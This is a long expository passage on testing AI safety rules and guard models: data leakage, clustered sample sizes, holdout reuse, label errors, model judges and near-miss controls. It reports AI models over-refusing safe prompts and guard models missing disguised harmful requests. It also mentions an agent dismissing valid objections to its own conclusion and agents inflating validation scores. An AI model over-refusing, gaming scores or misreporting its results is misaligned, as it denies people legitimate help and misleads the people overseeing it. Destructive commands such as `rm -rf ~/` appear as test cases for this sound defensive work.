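Scores can also reveal a leak. *Refnd* (2026), using data on small proteins, found much better predictions for test items that had very similar training items than for those that did not. A near-perfect score is another warning sign. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports a caption classifier with an AUC of 0.996, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC fell to 0.730 when both classes had the same formatting. Safety data is prone to the same problem when the unsafe cases come from incident reports and the safe ones from ordinary logs.

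Leave-one-family-out scoring checks the discovery method as a whole. The testers remove one family from the discovery and development cases, rerun discovery on the rest, and score the resulting rule on the removed family. They repeat this for every family and average the results. If the average is far below the score from a random split, the random split inflated the score by putting cases from the same family on both sides. Rescoring the finished rule family by family would not show this, because every family was used to produce that rule. Each rerun may produce a different rule, so the average describes the method, and the chosen rule still needs to be tested on the final cases.

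### How many independent cases a family is worth

Keeping each family of cases in the same split prevents leakage between splits, but cases from one family still provide less evidence than unrelated ones. For example, if the final split has 12 scenarios with 25 paraphrases each, those 300 cases provide less evidence than 300 unrelated cases would.

The within-family correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results agree inside a family. It is the share of the total variation in results that lies between families. With m cases in each family, the variance of the overall score is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor called the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

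design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.8,

300 / (1 + 24 × 0.8) = 300 / 20.2 ≈ 15.

The 300 cases give about as much information as 15 independent ones, so the margin of error is about 4.5 times as wide as it would be if all 300 were independent. A tester can narrow it by adding scenarios, but adding paraphrases hardly helps.

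| Scenarios | Paraphrases of each | Total cases | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 300 | 15 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 15 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 71 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

The 0.8 is an assumption, and testers should estimate ρ from their own development cases. ρ can be much lower: *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, even that correlation reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407.

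Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formulas for confidence intervals, which require a whole number of independent trials. A model that represents the families directly is better, but twelve families are few even for that. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, because with fewer the standard errors tend to be too small. Testers with 12 scenarios might do best to report the results for each one separately.

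The same care applies when people attack a rule by hand. If an expert tries a hundred commands, adapting each to the result of the last, Kaur counts them all as one trial. A second trial requires another person to start again without the first person's notes.

### Revising a rule after seeing its test failures

Suppose the keyword rule misses two cases in the final test, one that uses `shutil.rmtree` and one that uses `find ~ -delete`. The developers add both patterns, rerun the test and get a perfect score. The rule has improved a little, but the score overstates the improvement because it no longer shows how the rule would do on a deletion method nobody has listed. A rule could get a perfect score this way just by listing every case it had failed.

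Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the error can get, even with plenty of data. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled every example at random, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than half the time on fresh data. They used half of the examples for training and the other half as the holdout. An imagined analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the holdout but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

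Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the training and holdout scores. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program returns no more scores. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

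The guarantee holds only if the holdout cases are independent draws from one population, the holdout is large, and the analyst overfits no more often than the budget allows. By the formula in Dwork and colleagues' main theorem, answering 20 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the answers, would take over a million cases. They did not intend those constants for direct use, and in their experiment 10,000 cases were enough with looser settings that the proof doesn't cover. A safety test with 300 cases from 12 scenarios is still too small, and cases that share a scenario aren't independent.

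They also give a simpler bound that helps with small tests. Suppose the final test would wrongly pass a bad rule 1 time in 1,000 if the rule had been fixed in advance. If the rule is revised after k yes/no answers from the same test, the chance of wrongly passing the revised rule is at most 2ᵏ times as high. After three answers, it is at most 8 in 1,000. After ten, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. A list showing which of 300 cases failed reveals up to 300 yes/no answers.

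The simpler remedy is to score each revision on fresh cases. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* adopts the rule that held-out results become ordinary feedback once they guide a revision, and that the revision then needs a new held-out test. A team with 60 scenarios could seal them in three batches of 20. Each batch is used for one test and then joins the development cases. Since this allows only three tests, it makes sense to finish revising on the development cases before opening the first batch.

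Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect of reusing test examples in an automated loop. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest types, and the loop judged them on the same 2,000 examples. They used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check which accepted changes were real improvements. When the loop kept the change with the best score, 75 of about 390 accepted changes over 30 runs were not real improvements. Under their own method, the model was told only whether a change was accepted, and acceptance required stronger evidence as the rounds went on. This method accepted about 96 changes, all of them real improvements, and the final program was as good as the one from the simpler loop.

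Hiding the scores may not be the only reason no false changes got through. A conventional strict threshold, with no allowance for adaptive reuse, also let none through, although the final program improved by only 2.35 percentage points instead of about 7. The careless loop also produced a good program, since a useless change to a forest classifier does little harm, but a useless exception in a deletion rule could cause someone to lose their home folder.

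Reuse doesn't always do this much harm. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models on eight datasets and found that telling them only whether each attempt beat the previous best worked about as well as giving full scores. Good strategies also fit in a 32-token prompt, which left little room for quirks of the test data. But when agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the true one at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples, so the findings offer limited reassurance to someone patching a rule against a few hundred cases, where each patch can target a single failure.

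### Cases that a model has already seen in training

Even if a team keeps its final cases sealed, they are not independent if the language model that proposes or applies the rule was trained on them. This is likely for published test sets and well-known incidents. The problem remains when the rule is a fixed text pattern, because the model that suggested the pattern may have based it on those cases.

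Removing exact copies of test items from the training data isn't enough, because standard filters miss semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content as a test item in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on such duplicates. Scores rose on the duplicated items and on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, the duplicates could raise scores on the other items about as much as exact copies did. Sealing half of a public benchmark is therefore weak protection if the model has trained on rewordings of the other half.

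Testers can check whether a model has memorised cases. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) removed parts of test items that could not be inferred from the rest and asked three models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to fill them in. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated items than on items from existing benchmarks. But a model that fails to fill in the missing part may still have seen the item. It is safer to write final cases from incidents that happened after the model's training data ends, and to keep them off the internet and out of any service that trains on its users' input.

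### How far safety classifiers fall on unfamiliar sources

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a classifier's score depends on training and testing it with data from the same sources. The study combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models. With ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out a random fifth of the cases, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. It reached 0.997 on the official test sets supplied with six of the datasets. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

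The official test sets were held out in the usual sense, but they did not reveal the problem because they came from the same sources as the training data. The average also hides large differences.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy with the whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The gap arises partly because many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognising its dataset. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. This cannot account for the whole gap, because five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt still showed an average gap of 12.5 points. Accuracy fell further when a whole category of attack was held out. On two datasets of plainly harmful requests, it was 71.1% with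 one dataset held out at a time and 44.6% with both held out.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten published guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful requests. He measured their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones he wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

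These drops are harder to interpret. The new prompts hide harmful requests behind business or research purposes, so they are harder as well as unseen, and Young accepts that he cannot prove the models had trained on the public ones. The mix of cases also changed. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B allows 97.3% of harmless prompts but catches only 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates it would score about 27% on the new mix even if the new prompts were no harder. It scored 24.8%, so the change of mix accounts for most of its 26-point drop. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B predicts about 83%, so its fall to 33.8% must come mainly from the prompts themselves.

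Guard models' performance can drop further when the format of the cases changes as well as their source. *AgentDoG* (2026) used records of agents working through many steps with tools to test models trained mainly on single prompts and short dialogues. One of them, ShieldGemma, detected fewer than 10% of the unsafe records.

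## Choosing who writes the tests and who supplies the correct answers

A held-out split keeps the final cases away from the discovery program, but someone still has to write many of those cases and decide which ones are unsafe. The language model that proposed the rule is a poor choice for either job, even though it could do both in minutes. Models tend to write easy tests for their own guesses, and a model that labels the cases can repeat the mistake it made in the rule.

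### Whether a model tries to break its own rule

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's number task into a game for language models. The model receives three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It then alternates between guessing the rule and testing three numbers of its choice, 45 times in all. After each test, a program reports whether the numbers fit. The model gets no feedback on its guesses about the rule.

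The 80 test games cover 16 hidden rules, with five starting sets for each. Every starting set fits four of the rules, so you can't tell from the set alone which one is hidden. For example, the numbers 97, 67 and 37 are all prime, all positive and never increase, and they also fit the looser rule "contains a prime". Four games start with this set, each with a different one of these rules hidden.

Like Wason, Jhaveri and colleagues divided the number of tests that didn't fit the latest guess (incompatible tests) by the number that did (compatible tests). They ran eight models in eleven configurations, because three models ran both with and without written reasoning before each answer. With plain instructions, every configuration made more compatible tests than incompatible ones, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73% of games.

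Configurations with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often, but other factors mattered too. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B succeeded in 41% of games when it reasoned first and in 33% when it did not, even though its ratio was much lower with reasoning (0.14 against 0.50).

### Two remedies and where they failed

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had designed for people. One of them, Dual-Goal, has the model look for two rules at once, one for sets called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and one for sets called MED, which don't. The program answers "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A set outside the model's guess then becomes an example of something else the model has to describe, rather than just a wrong answer.

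Under Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of the previous example, builds a set with the opposite feature and tests whether the set still fits the rule. If it does, the feature probably doesn't matter. This method is easy to apply to the deletion rule. The command `rm -rf ~/` uses `rm`, but deleting the same folder from Python does the same damage, so `rm` isn't essential and the Python version is a paraphrased unsafe case. Running the same command on a build cache is harmless, so the target matters and the build cache version is a near-miss control.

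The paper's summary reports that the two instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six configurations that reasoned before answering. The averages for the other five look quite different.

| Configurations | Plain instructions | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 13% | 25% |

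Dual-Goal hurt Qwen3-32B without reasoning the most, reducing its success rate from 33% to 10%. Its effect also varied among the reasoning models. With Dual-Goal, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from succeeding in 6 of the 15 games about positive and negative numbers to 14, but from 13 of the 15 about odd and even numbers to 8. Dual-Goal also needs a hypothesis with a clear opposite, so Jhaveri and colleagues left it out of a second task. A safety rule has a clear opposite, so asking a model to describe safe deletions as well as destructive ones seems worth trying.

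They also tried to build the habit into the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on 72,000 test moves that a model had made under Think-in-Opposites. The fine-tuned models then played with plain instructions. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own moves, rose from 41% to 64%. The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained on the larger model's moves, rose from 21% to 59%.

Some of the gain carried over to a different task, in which a model must work out which objects switch on a machine. Training raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on this task from 57% to 77%. The smaller model's gains were too small to rule out chance. But the untrained Qwen3-32B reached 86% when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction. For a team that wants a better tester today, the instruction is cheaper than the training and probably works better.

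### Games in which only negative tests help

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in Wason's puzzle with categories of things, partly because models have probably seen the puzzle in training. In one game the model sees a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, and the hidden category is "animal". All three are also vertebrates, a narrower category, so the model's first guess is likely to be too narrow. Any other vertebrates it proposes will fit too, so it has to try something like three insects to learn that the category is wider. It has up to 20 turns and may guess the category whenever it is confident.

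Twelve models played 100 of these games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate, 75%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41%. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano came last with 12%. Positive tests, meaning those that fitted the model's current guess, made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites.

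Negative tests have a built-in advantage in these games. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the examples so that guesses would start out too narrow, and according to Klayman and Ha's analysis, a positive test can never refute such a guess. The correlation therefore shows that many models don't switch to the right kind of test when they need it. It isn't a reason for safety testers to prefer negative tests, because a discovered rule may just as well be too broad.

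In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, at least one of its guesses was about the spelling of the words, for example that they all began with the same letter. The keyword rule has a similar flaw, since it describes the characters in a command instead of what the command does.

Newer models have appeared since both experiments, and they differ widely in confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a confirmation-bias effect of 42 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but no detectable effect in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A team therefore can't assume from a model's capability whether it will test its own rule rigorously.

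A model can also raise the right objection to its own conclusion and then dismiss it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent, running on deepseek-v4-pro, that claimed to have refuted a hypothesis because no detector exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated. The agent wrote that its data might plausibly be harder than real data. It then dismissed this possibility with arguments that didn't address it, even though accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data with a stronger signal.

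### Separating the tester from the discoverer

The obvious remedy is to have someone else write the tests, and some evidence from people suggests that this helps. Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, gave 32 people the same wrong guess about Wason's rule, "even numbers ascending in twos". They told half that the guess came from someone called Peter and half that it was their own. After testing it, 10 of the 16 people told it was Peter's gave it up, compared with 4 of the 16 told it was their own. Tests that did not fit the guess but were expected to fit the true rule made up 32% of tests in the first group and 7% in the second, though that difference could be due to chance.

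This study is small, and the people in the second group had not thought of the guess themselves. Still, the result fits with how little telling people to be critical seems to help. Cowley and Byrne cite an earlier experiment in which Poletiek asked people to try to get their own hypothesis rejected. In 86% of their tests, the participants still expected the answer to support it.

Knowing a specific alternative helped much more. In another of Cowley and Byrne's experiments, some participants knew the true rule as well as Peter's wrong guess, and 90% of their tests were sets that didn't fit the guess but that they expected to fit the true rule. Among those who knew only the guess, the figure was 22%. A safety tester never knows the true rule, so can't reach 90%, but can name a suspected flaw before writing a case. A tester who suspects that the rule misses deletions done from Python knows what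 to write next, unlike one who suspects only that the rule may be wrong somewhere.

The tester should also work without seeing the discoverer's reasoning. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how far an earlier opinion sways a model that can check the facts itself. They asked language models with tools for running code, querying databases and inspecting files to judge whether another agent had done its job. Each model judged the work first without any hint, then again after reading one added sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

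That sentence overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved, then failed the agent anyway. In between 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge found and stated the right answer, then deferred to the supposed expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

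The tester needs the exact text of the rule, the policy it is meant to enforce and a description of the agent's tools. The discoverer's explanation of why its rule is right is an opinion, and the tester should not see it until the test cases are finished. The same applies to the discoverer's confidence and its own test results. A fresh session of the same model would not have seen this material, but it will probably share the discoverer's blind spots, so a different model or a person is better.

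The wording of the team's requests can also affect the judge's answers. Brown and colleagues found that a note asserting a particular error influenced the judge far more than a note asking it to check for that error. "Check whether this command deletes anything the user wants" is therefore a safer request than "This command is harmless, please confirm".

Brown and colleagues don't recommend hiding earlier opinions altogether, because they sometimes help. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the added sentence overturned 18% of correct verdicts but corrected 30% of wrong ones, and about a third of those corrections came from better checking. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable cut the harmful reversals to 5% and the helpful ones to 12%. For an answer key, the team could avoid some harmful reversals and still get some helpful corrections by having people label each case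 before they read the notes, then letting them change their labels afterwards. If the team keeps both labels, anyone can later see how much the notes affected people's answers.

### Writing the answer before running the rule

Cowley and Byrne had participants fill in a sheet for each test, stating why they chose it, whether it fitted Peter's guess and whether they expected it to fit the true rule. A test counted as an attempt to refute the guess only if the last two answers differed. Safety testers can use almost the same sheet. A case counts as an attempt to refute the safety rule only if the tester expects that, if the suspected flaw is real, the rule's output will differ from the correct answer.

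| Entry | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaw | The rule misses deletions that don't use `rm` | The rule blocks commands that only mention `rm -rf` |
| Command | `find ~ -delete` | `git commit -m "Remove rm -rf from script"` |
| Correct answer and reason | Unsafe, because it empties the home folder | Safe, because it saves a note about a change and deletes nothing |
| Output if the flaw is real | Allow | Block |
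| What this output would refute | The claim that the rule covers deletion of the home folder by any shell command | The claim that the rule leaves harmless commands alone |

The tester fills in every row before anyone runs the rule, so nobody can narrow the claim after a miss. If the team claims only that the rule holds at a certain rate, the tester should use the last row to record how many misses would refute that claim.

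The rule must never supply its own labels, but this can happen by accident. A team might take commands from a log recorded while the rule was already running and treat every blocked command as unsafe. A labelling guide that lists `rm -rf` as a sign of danger has a similar effect, because the labellers will apply the rule by hand. The guide should describe the harm, here the permanent loss of data the user wants to keep.

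Letting the model that discovered a rule also label the test cases is a subtler version of the same mistake. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, each model supplied the answers in its own games. When Bertolazzi and colleagues compared a sample of those answers with a person's, most models were right 85% to 95% of the time, and the errors had no detectable effect on the games' outcomes. But the hidden categories came from WordNet, a dictionary database, so the model's answers didn't determine what it had to find. A safety rule has no such database to define what is safe. If a model treats any folder called `tmp` as disposable, it may write that exception into the rule and also label every deletion of a `tmp` folder as safe. The rule would then pass, and the test could not reveal the mistake.

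For commands, the team can get part of the correct answer automatically by running each command on a disposable copy of a computer and listing the files that disappear. People then only have to decide whether the user would have wanted those files, which is usually easier than judging whether a line of code looks dangerous.

### How wrong labels make a perfect rule look bad

Suppose a rule flags every unsafe command and no safe ones. The testers run it on 200 near-miss controls, all labeled safe, but 10 of the labels (5%) are wrong because those commands would destroy data the user wants. The rule correctly flags all 10, and the testers count each one as a false positive. The measured false positive rate is therefore 5%, when the true rate is zero.

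If the team had decided to reject any rule with a false positive rate above 2%, it would now reject a perfect one. Worse, it might try to fix the rule by adding exceptions until the 10 commands got through, which would produce a dangerous rule with a perfect score.

Most rules aren't perfect, and for them the label errors mix with real ones. Let e be the share of the "safe" cases that are really unsafe, f the rule's true false positive rate and r the share of the mislabelled cases that it flags. Then

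measured false positive rate = (1 − e) × f + e × r.

With e = 5%, f = 3% and r = 90%, the measured rate is 2.85% + 4.5%, or about 7.4%. More than half of the apparent false positives are errors in the answer key. Near-miss controls are especially prone to this because testers choose them to look like unsafe cases, so a labeller can easily mislabel one. The opposite error, labelling a safe case unsafe, makes a good rule seem to miss dangers.

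An error rate of 5% is realistic for human labellers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), paid labellers who had passed a ten-example quiz judged whether language models' responses were harmful. The researchers checked 90 of these labels and agreed with 95% of them. They considered the labels reliable, which is true for many purposes, but a 5% error rate may be too high for measuring a false positive rate of 1% or 2%.

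Re-checking every case that the rule appears to get wrong helps, but on its own it favours the rule. Suppose a weaker rule flags six of the 10 mislabelled commands and lets four through. Checking its apparent errors will correct the six labels, but the other four dangerous commands will stay in the key as safe, so the rule's misses will count as correct answers. To avoid this, the team should also re-check a random sample of the cases where the rule and the key agree, and the people checking shouldn't know whether the two agreed on a given case.

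### Two labellers and a separate pile for disputes

A second labeller catches many of these errors before the test begins. If each labeller gets 5% of the 200 controls wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.25%, which is less than one command. They will disagree on 9.5%, or about 19 commands, which the team can review more closely. But if both mislabel the same 10 misleading commands, their labels will agree and all 10 errors will stay in the answer key.

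High agreement can be an illusion when nearly all the cases have the same answer. Two labellers who each marked a random 95% of commands as safe would agree 90.5% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For these two labellers, 90.5% agreement would give a kappa of zero, and 97% would give 0.68. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, the accuracy of the answers was mostly between 85% and 95%, but their kappas ranged from 0.34 to 0.98. It makes sense to shuffle near-miss controls and unsafe cases together before labelling, because kappa is then more informative and the labellers can't guess an answer from the name of the list.

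A short discussion settles disagreements that are slips, but others remain because the policy is unclear. For example, one labeller may think a folder of old log files is rubbish, while another points out that an auditor might ask for it. Forcing an answer would hide the problem, and dropping the case would make the test easier than real use. The team should report such cases separately.

A team can still use the disputed cases to put bounds on the false positive rate. Suppose that 19 of the 200 controls remain in dispute and the rule flags 8 of them, along with 4 of the 181 that both labellers call safe. If the 8 were unsafe and the other 11 safe, the false positive rate would be 4/192, or 2.1%. If the 8 were safe and the other 11 unsafe, it would be 12/189, or 6.3%. A team with a 5% limit can't tell whether this rule meets it until someone settles the policy on those cases.

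### How reliable model judges are

Labelling by hand is slow, and many safety evaluations use language models instead. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how well this works when people try to defeat a model's safety training. The researchers collected responses to 100 harmful requests from four open models under five methods of attack, and obtained 6,642 human labels. They compared four automatic judges with the human labels on a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

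A panel of model judges did not solve the problem, because the judges made the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges misjudged. A majority vote among models can therefore give a wrong label that looks well supported.

These results don't mean that model judges are useless in general. The researchers labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. People rated just 1,437 of the 6,642 responses as harmful, so by their ratings the first judge had wrongly flagged most of them. The four judges are also older models. The human labels followed one policy, which counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, so a judge with a different policy would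 disagree with some labels without being wrong.

Judges can do very well on narrower questions. Jhaveri and colleagues used language models to decide, for example, whether "the numbers are in decreasing order" means the same as "descending". A person who checked 800 of the judges' decisions agreed with at least 98.5% in each of four groups. It makes sense to measure a judge against human labels on the same kind of cases it will label, because near-miss controls and paraphrased unsafe cases are meant to be confusing, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how well it will handle them.

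### Learning rules from false warnings

Wrong labels can also enter earlier, in the records from which a program discovers its rules. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested how much these errors matter. A language model planned moves in a small grid world and received a warning, without explanation, after each dangerous move. It used the pattern of warnings to write safety rules for its next attempts. In one world, it inferred that pushing a box from the north was dangerous and pushing it from the west was safe.

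Gallego then added false warnings to between 5% and 50% of the safe moves. At 50%, the hidden safety score fell by an average of 15% across five worlds. It didn't fall at all in two worlds, but fell by 59% in another. The false warnings were random, so a safe move could trigger a warning in one attempt but not the next, whereas a real danger triggered one every time. One learned rule relied on this difference and counted a move as dangerous only after warnings in at least two attempts.

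In a world where the model had to go round a track in the right direction, performance collapsed with 5% false warnings but, unexpectedly, recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that the model gave too much weight to false warnings when they were rare, and learned to discount single warnings only when false ones were common. With so few runs, the result could also be due to chance.

Discovery can therefore tolerate many random errors, but only because repetition exposes them. A monitor that raised an alarm at every `rm -rf`, harmless or not, would make the same error each time, and the program would learn the keyword rule from it. Random errors in the final answer key don't cancel out either, as the perfect rule's 5% shows.

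Gallego did not test missed dangers at different rates, but he expects them to be worse, because no amount of repetition reveals a danger that never triggers a warning. There is a hint of this in his comparison condition, where the model learned from its visible reward alone and every report said there had been no safety warnings, whatever had happened. On the track, the model first went the right way, but after two rounds of reflection it had switched to the most harmful route. The equivalent in a log of deletions is a lost folder that nobody has noticed yet. The deletion is still recorded as "safe", and a discovery program may write an exception to fit that record.

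## Building near-miss controls: safe cases that look unsafe

To find out whether a rule is too broad, testers need safe cases that it might wrongly flag. The most informative near-miss controls differ from an unsafe case in only one respect, so if the rule flags both, testers know which difference it ignores.

### Winston's arches

The idea of a near miss comes from the computer scientist Patrick Winston. In his 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, he studied how a program could learn a concept from a handful of examples. He later explained the idea with toy blocks in a lecture at MIT.

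A teacher first shows the program an arch: two upright blocks with a third across the top. The program records facts such as that the uprights support the top block and that the top block is white, but one example doesn't show which of these facts matter. The teacher then takes the top off and says that the result is not an arch. The only change in the program's description is that the support has gone, so it replaces "support" with "must support". Next, the teacher puts the top back, pushes the uprights together and says that this isn't an arch either, so the program adds that the uprights must not touch. Winston called these two cases near misses.

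The teacher also shows an arch with a red top, so the program learns that the top need not be white. Cardiff University's *A Blocks World Learning Example* summarises the method as using further examples of a concept to widen the definition and near misses to narrow it.

Near misses are very informative because each one changes so little. If the teacher had removed the top and pushed the uprights together at once, the program couldn't have identified which change mattered.

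In a safety test, the concept is "unsafe action", so a near miss is a safe action that looks unsafe. The testers already know the correct answers and check the rule against them.

### From contrast sets to current tests

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to test sets for language models. Such test sets often contain accidental clues. In one that tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the answer is yes, so a model can gain points just by spotting them. Experts therefore edit existing test items just enough to change the correct answer, leaving any such clues in place. The edited versions of one original form a contrast set, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. Gardner and colleagues did this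 for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests programs that detect hate speech. It has 18 groups of hateful posts and 11 groups of harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Some of the groups came from interviews with staff at organisations that deal with online hate, who complained that moderation systems flagged people for quoting hateful posts to condemn them. The test confirmed this problem in Perspective, a commercial model from Google's Jigsaw unit, which caught 98.6% of posts that openly expressed hatred of a group but correctly passed only 15.6% of posts that quoted such a statement to denounce it.

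*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) did the same for chatbots that refuse requests. It has 250 safe questions of ten kinds, such as how to kill weeds or build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, became "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. The paper blames "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to certain words, as the keyword rule does to an extreme degree.

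Leading models now pass XSTest easily, but they still have trouble with some of its successors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several collections in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. They refused 6.2% to 32.8% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a larger collection of safe prompts that look unsafe, and 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, from 2025.

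These refusals came from the models themselves. Anthropic also runs a separate classifier in front of Claude Opus 5, which blocked a further 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Testers who run near misses only on the model would greatly undercount how many the whole system blocks, so they should test each part separately and then the whole system.

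XSTest can still expose a weak classifier. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in safety switch that refused 99.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of its safe ones. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flagged only 4.8% of the safe prompts as unsafe.

### Building a pair

Testers can build a near-miss control from a known unsafe case in five steps.

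1. List the features that the rule responds to. For the keyword rule, the only one is the characters `rm -rf`. If a language model applies the rule, testers have to guess, and likely candidates are particular words and the general topic.
2. Work out what makes the original case harmful. `rm -rf ~/` did harm because the shell ran it, the folder held files that existed nowhere else, and the user wanted to keep them. Without any one of these, the command would have been safe.
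3. Change one of these conditions and nothing else. Above all, keep the features from the first step.
4. Confirm that the result really is safe.
5. Record the unsafe case and the safe one as a pair, with a note of the difference between them.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a tester turns `rm -rf ~/` into `rm -r build/cache`, changing the options as well as the folder. The keyword rule lets the new command through only because the `f` is missing, so the test wrongly looks like a success.

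Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in *RefusalBench* on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set poses the same task for proteins of increasing biological risk. They took more precautions than most, checking before they ran any model that requests at the three risk levels did not differ significantly in length and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. But the requests within a set still differ in more than the protein. In the example they publish, the low-risk and high-risk versions also name different software and ask for different binding strengths. Such differences may even out over 47 sets, but a model's answers to one set can't show for certain that the protein caused any difference between them.

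A control can also be too obviously safe. *The Safety Operator* (2026) reports that models almost never refuse requests with an explicitly protective purpose, such as explaining security measures to prevent an attack. Its safe prompts instead use an educational or narrative framing and share sensitive words with their unsafe counterparts. Models refused about 18% to 20% of these prompts, but some are borderline, so some of the refusals may be justified.

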